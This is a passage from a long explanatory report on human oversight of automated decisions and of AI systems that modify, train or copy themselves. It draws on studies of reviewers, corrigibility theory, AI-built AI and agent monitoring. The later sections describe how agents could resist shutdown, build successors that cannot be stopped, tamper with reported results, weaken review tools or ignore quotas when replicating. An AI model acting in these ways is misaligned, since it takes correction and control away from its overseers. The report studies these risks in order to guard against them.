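No group in the trial worked without AI, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better without it. Those who received wrong advice were exposed to misleading suggestions and also missed out on good ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The article also reports that people defer more when an output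 is harder to verify, which is when a checkpoint most needs an independent source.

Explanations and experience don't reliably solve the problem. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm over several rounds, even after being told how it worked. More training in the subject may help. In a small breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that a higher level of radiological training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. But the cases were written descriptions, so the result may not apply to doctors reading real images.

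A well-placed warning seems to help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each suggestion, based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The warnings will fail if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

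Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

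### When the advice is biased

A reviewer can also reject much of what the software recommends and still let a fault through. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more by choosing people who performed well. The applicants were real participants who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return.

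Some of the professionals chose alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that professionals were equally likely to follow a fair AI and a generic one. People who chose alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

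The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI's advice. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, but the AI's bias still influenced their choices enough to reverse the overall result.

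The experiment used a simple AI and artificial tasks, so the effect in a real bank could be much larger or smaller. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters working alone produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Recruiters working with the AI produced the fairest lists, and more deliberation made the results fairer.

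### When people and AI do better together

These conflicting results are typical. In 2024 Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, which Li and colleagues summarise. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. If a bank's software is more accurate than its human reviewer, adding her review may therefore make the bank's decisions worse, as the earlier calculation of the value of review also showed.

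The experiments in the meta-analysis used older AI, but some newer results fit the pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI to diagnose patients. In a randomised trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the physicians gained almost nothing from having access to it.

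AI helped more when the task was to find something specific in an image. The largest trial in Sánchez's review randomised almost 106,000 Swedish women to have their screening mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two readers. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, so readers did not seem to miss more dangerous cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

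The Swedish trial is a good model for testing a checkpoint because it compared two complete ways of working and followed the women afterwards. A bank could similarly assign applications at random to an officer alone, the software alone, or an officer with the software, and compare the mistakes. The bank could not work out how well the officer and the software perform together from the accuracy of each alone.

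### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A checkpoint that works in its first year may fail later if reviewers forget how to do the task themselves. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancer. Before clinics started using AI routinely, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4%, Sánchez reports.

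The drop is large, but the study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of it. Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that AI erodes skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

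| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that almost none of this gain remained once the AI was removed.

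The Norwegian trial doesn't settle the question either. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the drop in the other study. Most doctors performed about 100 to 300 examinations with AI, and several years of daily use might have a different effect. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

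Even before this research is conclusive, a bank should have each officer regularly decide some applications without the software, as the warehouse managers could, and compare her accuracy on them with the year before. If her accuracy has fallen, the bank should give her more unaided work before relying on her to catch the software's mistakes.

### Four tests of a reviewer

The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the EU AI Act to require tests of human oversight. A bank can already run four.

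| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How often the officer stops known mistakes | Whether she would stop mistakes nobody thought to plant |
| Blind second review | How far the software's recommendation changes decisions | Who is right, unless somebody checks the facts |
| Time per case | That some reviews were too quick to be real | That a slow review was careful |
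| Override rate | A sudden change that needs investigation | Whether the overrides, or the approvals, were right |

The bank plants errors by changing the software's recommendation on some of the applications it gives the officer. Anthropic tested people's approvals in Claude Code in much the same way. If the bank plants 80 errors over several months and the officer stops 56, her measured catch rate is 70%, and her true rate is probably between 59% and 79%. The bank must be able to intercept any planted error she approves before it reaches an applicant.

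The errors a bank plants to test a loan reviewer should be varied, and rare enough that she is no more suspicious than on a normal day. If all the errors are obvious, such as a recommended loan for someone with no income, the test will overstate how well she catches mistakes. The bank should also count the correct recommendations she rejects. It should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when.

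In a blind second review, another officer decides the same application without seeing the software's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Suppose the second officer agrees with the software on 85% of 300 applications, and the first officer, who saw its recommendations, agrees on 98%. The difference is 39 applications, probably because the software influenced the first officer or because the two officers judge applications differently. A third officer who also works blind can show how much officers disagree when neither has seen the recommendations. Somebody then has to check the disputed applications against the bank statements, since the software's recommendation may have led the first officer to the right decision.

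Time per case is the easiest test to run because most software already records it. An officer who approves a 12-page file in eight seconds cannot have read it. But an officer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be on the phone, and if managers set a minimum time, officers will leave files open until it has passed. The bank learns more by comparing how long an officer spent on files where she caught a planted error with how long she spent on files where she missed one. If she misses most of the errors when she spends less than two minutes on a file, the bank has some evidence of how long a check needs to take.

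### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Managers often look at override rates first because they are easy to count, but a low rate doesn't show whether review works. If the officer overrides 0.3% of recommendations, the software may almost always be right. She could also lack the time to check, expect trouble if she disagrees, or have no information that could reveal a mistake.

Officers with the same override rate can also differ greatly in ability. If the software is wrong about 200 of 10,000 applications, an excellent officer overrides exactly those 200, a rate of 2%. An officer who overrides 200 at random has the same rate, but she corrects only about four mistakes and makes about 196 new ones. A high rate doesn't show that review works either, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected the AI's advice and still let its bias affect their decisions.

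The override rate becomes useful when the bank combines it with the other tests, because the bank can then find problems it would miss with only one test. Suppose a blind review, checked against the documents, finds that the software is wrong 2% of the time. If the officer overrides 30 of 10,000 recommendations, she can have corrected at most 30 of about 200 errors, or 15%. If she caught 70% of the planted errors, they were probably easier than the real ones, or she recognised them as tests.

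### Whether requiring review does harm

Some critics think laws requiring human review can make matters worse. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these laws expect, so the laws give a false sense of security. A government can answer objections to an unreliable or unjust algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so introduce a system it might otherwise have had to abandon.

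The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the requirement. If the government would have abandoned the algorithm, a weak human check helped put a bad system into use. If the government would have used the algorithm without any human check, even a reviewer who catches 15% of the errors may help some people, provided she doesn't overturn too many correct decisions. Critics and defenders of these laws often disagree because they assume different alternatives.

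Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human reviewer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the company that designed the system. Li and colleagues apply the idea to people who oversee AI without adequate evidence, time or powers. If the loan officer wrongly confirms a refusal after 63 seconds, her name is on the file, even though a manager decided that she would get 400 applications a day.

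Human review sometimes works, as it did on the recruitment platform and in Allegheny County, where call workers noticed faulty scores. This is one reply to both critics and a good reason not to abolish review, but a bank that has never tested its own officers still doesn't know whether they catch errors. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) accepts that human judgement can help at several stages. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability.

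Green proposes moving much of the responsibility from the individual to the institution. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and evidence before the system goes into use. For the bank, this would mean running the tests on a trial group of applications before the software recommends anything to real customers.

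*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, also recommends a broader system of oversight, with clear guidelines on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance. The professionals in the experiment had asked for guidance and feedback. In interviews, though, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so guidelines will help little if the company rewards something other than following them.

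Institutional review is particularly important for detecting discrimination, which may not be visible in a single case. Each professional in the experiment made only 12 choices, while the researchers could compare nearly 17,000. A loan officer may have a plausible reason for every woman she refuses. Only someone who compares thousands of applications can see that women get fewer loans than men with the same income and savings.

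But an institution can be a poor reviewer too. A bank that has paid for the software and cut its staff has an incentive to plant errors that are easy to catch and to explain away bad results. So the people who run the tests should not report to the manager responsible for the number of loans, and a regulator should be able to see the results. A quarterly committee also meets too late to help an applicant whose salary the software has just misread. The bank still needs an officer who can check the bank statements and stop the refusal, and its records should show how many applications she was given that day and who set the number.

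## Keeping self-modification under human approval

Whenever a system changes, some of what a reviewer has learned about where it makes mistakes becomes outdated. A developer who makes the change knows about it and can test the new version, but if the system changes itself, people may not find out unless separate software records the change and holds it until a person approves it.

### Four ways a system can change itself

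The table lists four kinds of self-modification, starting with the easiest to review, and takes the company's travel agent as an example.

| What changes | Example | What a reviewer can inspect | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | The agent notes that the office manager prefers cheap fares | The note, in ordinary language | How the note will affect later bookings |
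| Tools and surrounding code | It writes itself a faster payment program | Every changed line, and tests of the old and new versions | Effects on distant parts of a large program |
| Weights | It retrains its model on its own past bookings | The training data, the settings, and behaviour before and after | What the changed numbers mean |
| Design or training of a successor | It chooses the data and writes the training code for its replacement | All of the above, plus the design | Mistakes that the successor and its tests share |

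Changes that are easy to read can still do a lot of harm. If the agent notes that "the manager has approved all fares under €5,000", anyone who reads the note can see the problem, but the agent may write dozens of notes a day. The company should therefore approve them by type rather than one at a time. It could let the agent save seat preferences freely, under a kind of pre-approved change plan, and keep spending limits in software that the agent cannot edit.

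Reviewing code works well if there is a finished version to examine before it runs, but some agents don't produce one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which fixes faults in software and changes its own tools during a task, and Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own code while running. To keep these changes under human approval, the developer has to make the agent write them to a separate copy, which other software starts only after a person approves them.

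Weights are much harder to review because a model has billions of them and people can predict little of its future behaviour by reading them. Reviewers have to rely on the training data and on tests. When a system trains its successor, it may also have written those tests. If it wrongly treats every hotel booking as refundable, it may train its successor to do the same and then mark the successor's answers as correct.

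### A system that rewrites its own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help it achieve its goals. If the goals were right, such a proof would be better than any human review, but in practice nobody can produce one for a real AI system.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked an agent from an archive. That agent studied records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent then took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. The program favoured agents with high scores and few descendants,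 but it could pick any agent in the archive.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes were modest and readable. For example, the agents learned to view selected lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one.

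The improvements also worked with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. In a comparison run where the original agent wrote all the changes, the early gains tapered off quickly. This suggests the agents had become better at improving themselves as well as at coding. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are old, but the method should work with newer models too.

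As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues ran each agent in a sandbox with a time limit and let it change only its own Python code. The language model's weights stayed frozen, and the agents could not edit the program that picked parents and kept the archive. The archive records which agent made each change, so a reviewer can trace a feature back to its origin. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour.

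However, the test score decided which agents survived, and no agent needed a person's approval. Human review would have been feasible, since a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced fewer than six new agents a day. But a reviewer who approved only improvements would have blocked the best agent, because two of its ancestors scored lower than their own parents. It therefore makes sense to let agents experiment freely inside the sandbox and require approval before any version leaves it.

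Selecting agents by test score can also preserve faults that the test doesn't measure. Suppose an agent saves time by skipping a confirmation before it deletes files. If this raises its score, its descendants will probably inherit the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated selection could amplify such faults and make the code too complex for people to understand. They suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can stop the rest, and the system cannot modify that part.

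*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that systems such as Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If a developer writes the human approval step into that procedure, the system can edit that step too. The approval step therefore has to run on a separate machine, under an account the system cannot use.

### Whether successors stay correctable

A system that accepts correction might build one that doesn't. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Among other things, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, must not deceive them, and must preserve their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems. Any new agents it creates must also be corrigible.

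Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button to see whether anyone could design such a system. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well an outcome serves its goals. If it expects more utility from working than from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it expects more from shutting down, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

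One proposed solution, utility indifference, adds a correction to the value of shutting down so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. For each action a, the correction is

f(a) = (expected value of the work if nobody presses the button) − (expected value of shutting down if somebody does).

This correction removes the agent's reason to cause or prevent a button press, and the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button. But the correction fails when the agent builds another system. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can include a function that stops the machines when somebody presses the button, or finish slightly sooner by leaving that function out. The following example uses invented values to show how the correction works.

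| | Machines that stop | Machines that don't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Value if somebody presses it, before the correction | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | +99 | +1,100 |
| Value if somebody presses it, after the correction | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function to gain a single point. It would do the same if the −1,000 were −1,000,000, because the correction always cancels the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will not accept any loss, however small, to make its successors obey a shutdown command.

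Soares and colleagues also reject penalising the agent for building systems that people can't stop, because it would then have a reason to look for a system that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. Instructing the agent to preserve the shutdown function above all else is no better, because the agent might use enormous resources checking the function again and again. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

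Their proof assumes an agent that maximises an explicit utility function, and programmers who can specify what a safe shutdown is, which they admit is unrealistic. Today's language models have no such function that a programmer could read or correct, so the proof doesn't predict what they will do. But it shows that a system can shut down perfectly on command and still have no reason to build a successor that can be shut down. A developer who has tested shutdown on one model therefore has to test it again on the next, including on every process the new model has started.

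### When an agent would change its own goals

A system that can edit itself might also edit its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that whether an agent has an incentive to do so depends on how it evaluates its future.

| Agent | How it evaluates a change to itself | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have after the change | Adopts a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy |
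| Ignorant | By its current goals, without foreseeing that the change will affect its later actions | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its current goals, foreseeing how it will act after the change | Makes only changes that serve its current goals equally well |

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the command because it will then rate every game as perfect. A realistic agent does not use it, because its current goal is to win and it predicts that its future self would stop trying.

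*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argued that an agent will not choose to alter its own goals, but assumed that it changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues later proved the stronger result that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, even when it is free to choose among equally good options.

This is reassuring only if the original goals were right. A realistic agent also resists its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goals, because the correction makes things worse by its current goals. The proof doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins either, since that leaves the agent's goals unchanged.

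Making an agent unsure of its goals, as in the off-switch game, may not stop it from resisting shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which it can learn about by observing them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it could drug people.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent plans perfectly and knows what every modification would do to it, but real agents do neither. A travel-booking agent that shortens its own instructions to work faster may not notice it has removed the rule about passport details, which makes it more like the ignorant agent than the realistic one. Its developer shouldn't rely on it to recognise which changes are dangerous, and should keep its goals, limits and approval rules where it can't edit them.

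### How far AI already builds AI

The most consequential form of self-modification is an AI system designing and training its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls this "recursive self-improvement" if the system does all the work, and states that "we are not there yet". But AI already does much of the work, according to AI companies' own figures.

| Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
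|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Agents' work in OpenAI's research organisation, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI (self-reported) |
| OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern", September 2026 | Reached | OpenAI (self-reported) |

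AI's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025. This share counts lines of code, regardless of how useful they are. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

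The 26% figure, the share of work that Claude "leads", is more relevant to self-improvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used internal records to rate its work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share was below 1% in February. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. The company's own models made the ratings, so outsiders should check a sample before relying on the trend.

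OpenAI defines a research intern as an AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, which measures how much the agents work rather than how much they discover.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that AI does well at the parts of research where people have already set the goal and the measure of success. In one such test, models had to speed up the code that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

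Claude did less well at judging what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better one. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

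### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting a self-sustaining loop. If each new generation of models takes 20% more work than the last but makes research only 10% faster, the time between generations grows by about 9%. If each generation makes research 30% faster instead, the time shrinks by about 8%, and progress keeps accelerating for as long as both figures hold. The companies have not published figures for both the extra work and the speedup.

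The work that remains with people also limits how fast research can go. If researchers need a fifth of a project's time to choose the problem and judge the results, AI can make the project at most five times faster, even if it does everything else instantly. Human review of code has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded that AI had clearly made AI researchers more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress much. He wrote before Anthropic published its August figures, so his conclusion may need updating. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* questions whether Anthropic's June report is marketing hype and interprets it as a case for more computing power.

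Anthropic replies that research rarely depends on brilliant ideas, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models already do well. This seems right about much of the work, but the company's own best example shows that an automated researcher can do extremely well on the measure people gave it without solving the problem they cared about. Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

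### How small risks add up

Developers don't need a self-sustaining loop to have a serious review problem. They only need a large number of changes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 changes to itself, each with a probability of 0.001 of being harmful, and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes they see. A harmful change gets past a reviewer who reads everything with probability 0.2, so the chance that at least one gets through is

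1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.2)^1000, or about 18%.

| What the reviewers read | Chance that at least one harmful change gets through |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% |
| A random tenth of the changes | 60% |
| The riskiest tenth, if it contains 70% of the harmful changes | 36% |
| Every change | 18% |

As with the bank's loan applications, reading a random sample does little to stop mistakes, and here a sample of 100 changes would usually contain no harmful ones. Software that can pick out risky changes, such as those that affect payments or permissions, helps the developer much more.

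Even if reviewers read every change, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that a harmful one gets through. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have to catch about 95% of the harmful changes. If the system makes 10,000 changes instead of 1,000, reviewers who read them all and catch 80% of the harmful ones have an 86% chance of missing at least one. They would need to catch 98% to bring this back to 18%. At the rate of Zhang and colleagues' agents, 1,000 changes would take about six months, but a company with thousands of agents could make them in a day.

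The calculation treats the changes as independent, which is optimistic because one harmful change can weaken the review of later ones. Suppose the 100th change breaks the software that shows reviewers what has changed, and nobody notices. The chance that at least one of the remaining 900 changes does harm and gets through then rises from 16% to 59%. Changes to logs, tests and review tools therefore need the strictest approval, even if they look like routine maintenance.

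Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. For example, one change might let the travel agent read passport details to fill in forms, and another might let it send its working notes to an outside service to save storage. A reviewer who sees them a month apart may approve both without noticing that the notes could now contain passport details. To catch such combinations, the developer should regularly compare the whole system with the last version that people examined in full, and be able to return to that version.

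### Reviewing with AI help

No team can read every change made by thousands of agents, so developers increasingly have AI do it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to the company's code. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks used at the time had missed those bugs, so the estimate roughly indicates how much AI can add to human review.

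If the AI catches a third of the harmful changes that people miss, the 18% in the example falls to about 12%. But people may read less carefully when they know an AI has checked the code. If their catch rate falls from 80% to 60% and the AI still catches a third of what they miss, the chance rises to 23%, higher than with no AI. The two effects cancel when the human rate falls to 70%. In the code review study, automated reviews became much more common while the share of changes with a human review fell, though growing output probably explains part of this.

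An AI reviewer may also share the faults of the AI that wrote the change. If both are copies of the same model, the reviewer will often miss the other's mistakes. It helps to use a model from another developer, or to keep an older reviewer whose weights the new system can't alter. The developer can plant harmful changes to measure how many the reviewer catches, as the bank did with its loan officers.

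Human reviewers see little of what Anthropic's own agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any moment on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 went to people, Mint reports.

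One flagged transcript in 2,000 therefore reached a human. If 1% of the flagged transcripts contained a real problem, there would be 1,000 problems a week, and people could see at most 50 of them. This may still work if the software ranks the transcripts well, so the most useful human task may be to check the ranking by reading a random sample of the transcripts ranked near the bottom.

Developers could also spend more on safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that equally helped safety and capability as capability work.

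### Approving successors or slowing them down

Developers, employees and researchers have proposed several ways to keep people in charge as AI takes over more of the research, and the proposals differ in who has veto power.

| Proposal | When somebody decides | Who can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' thresholds for research ability | When a model reaches a set level | The developer | It sets the level and runs the tests |
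| Embedded outside evaluators | Whenever they find a problem | Usually still the developer | Access doesn't include a power to stop |
| Approval of each successor | Before training, and before the successor works on the next model | A named person, preferably from outside | Costs time, and depends on tests |
| Coordinated pacing | When research passes an agreed speed or ability | Several developers and governments together | Hard to verify |

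The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that speed for several months. A company may have trained several successors by the time it has measured this, so a threshold based on speed works better for checking earlier predictions than for deciding when to stop.

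Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to ignore its own thresholds. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what employees have. They could, for example, check the 26% figure or find out whether anyone read the flagged transcripts. This oversight is valuable, but it amounts to control only if an evaluator can pause a training run or the company has agreed in advance to stop when an evaluator objects.

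In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the signatories included senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their request carries more weight because they know the technology and have some reason to play down its dangers. But the number of signatories isn't evidence that a slowdown would work.

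Anthropic's June report, which Clark co-wrote, sets out what would make a pause credible. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

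Industry leaders and politicians disagree about whether such controls are necessary. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would set a safe pace on their own. President Trump called fears about AI's risks a hoax and rejected new rules.

The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes 23 measures intended to be worthwhile even if automated research never becomes dangerous, beginning with more public information about how far companies have automated their research. The think tank wants to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that a government could misuse. Public information meets these conditions well, but it doesn't prevent companies from automating further.

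A single company could introduce approval of each successor without waiting for a treaty. It should require approval before a major training run and again before the new model starts work on the one after it. Approval at release comes too late, because a company can use a model internally first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The approver should see a safety case that includes:

- the data and code that the existing model chose or wrote for its successor
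- results from tests that the existing model neither wrote nor graded
- a demonstration that people can stop the successor and every process it has started
- a list of the systems and accounts that the successor will be able to use

Approving a successor might take a few weeks, which puts the developer at a disadvantage if a competitor doesn't wait. But a developer has far fewer successors to approve than code changes, so experts can spend those weeks on a single decision. If the approver refuses or doesn't reply, the existing model continues its work and the successor stays in the sandbox, without access to the code that trains the next model.

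## Keeping self-replication under human approval

An AI system that copies itself unchanged raises a different problem from one that trains a successor. People may already have tested the copied model thoroughly, so the main questions are how many copies exist, where they run and whether anyone can stop them all.

### What counts as a copy

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, count something as a copy only if it is running, does everything the original does and would keep running if the original stopped. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds that the system makes the copy on other machines without human supervision and that the copy includes the model's weights, the application code and the software it runs on.

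Independence matters because most commercial agents don't hold their own weights. A company's travel-booking agent, for instance, probably sends its requests to a model on the developer's servers. If it starts a second agent, the developer can stop both by cutting off access to the model. This is why Pan and colleagues at Fudan University mainly tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

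A rule limited to independent copies would miss some actions that a person should approve.

| What the agent does | Is it an independent copy? | What a person should approve |
|---|---|---|
| Starts helpers that use the same hosted model | No, because the developer can cut them off | Their number, lifetime and computing budget |
| Stores its weights on another machine without running them | Not yet | The transfer, because anyone who finds the file can run it |
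| Installs and runs its own weights on another machine | Yes | Each case, beforehand |
| Installs and runs another developer's model | No, because it is a different system | Each case, because nobody may be watching the new system |

Copying is authorised if someone with the power to allow it approved it in advance. An engineer who starts a hundred agents for an approved project has authorised them. When an agent starts helpers, they are authorised only if the agent's grant of authority allows them, and only within its limits.

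### Approving numbers instead of copies

About 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If we assume, for illustration, that each ran for an hour, the company would start 720,000 agents a day. Spending one minute approving each start would take 12,000 hours a day, which would occupy 1,500 people working eight-hour days, and they would learn almost nothing new from each request.

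A person can instead approve a group of agents once and limit their number, lifetime and computing budget. In a busy season, the office manager might allow 20 travel agents at a time, each for up to two hours, and no more than 200 agent-hours a week.

The limit on the number of agents has to apply to the whole group. If each agent may start three helpers, and each helper may start three more, one agent becomes 364 after five rounds without any of them breaking its own limit. The two-hour lifetime limit stops forgotten agents, but an agent can start a replacement just before its time is up. The 200-hour budget limits this, because twenty agents that kept replacing themselves would use it up in ten hours and then all stop.

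Starting more copies can also be a legitimate part of an agent's job. One test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* asks an agent to balance the load on an AI service, where the operator may want more copies. The report warns that such an agent could disregard resource quotas or instructions not to proliferate, and so take computing power from other critical services. The platform that starts the agents should therefore enforce the limits. If customers need more than 20 agents, their requests can wait in a queue until the manager raises the limit.

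### The red line

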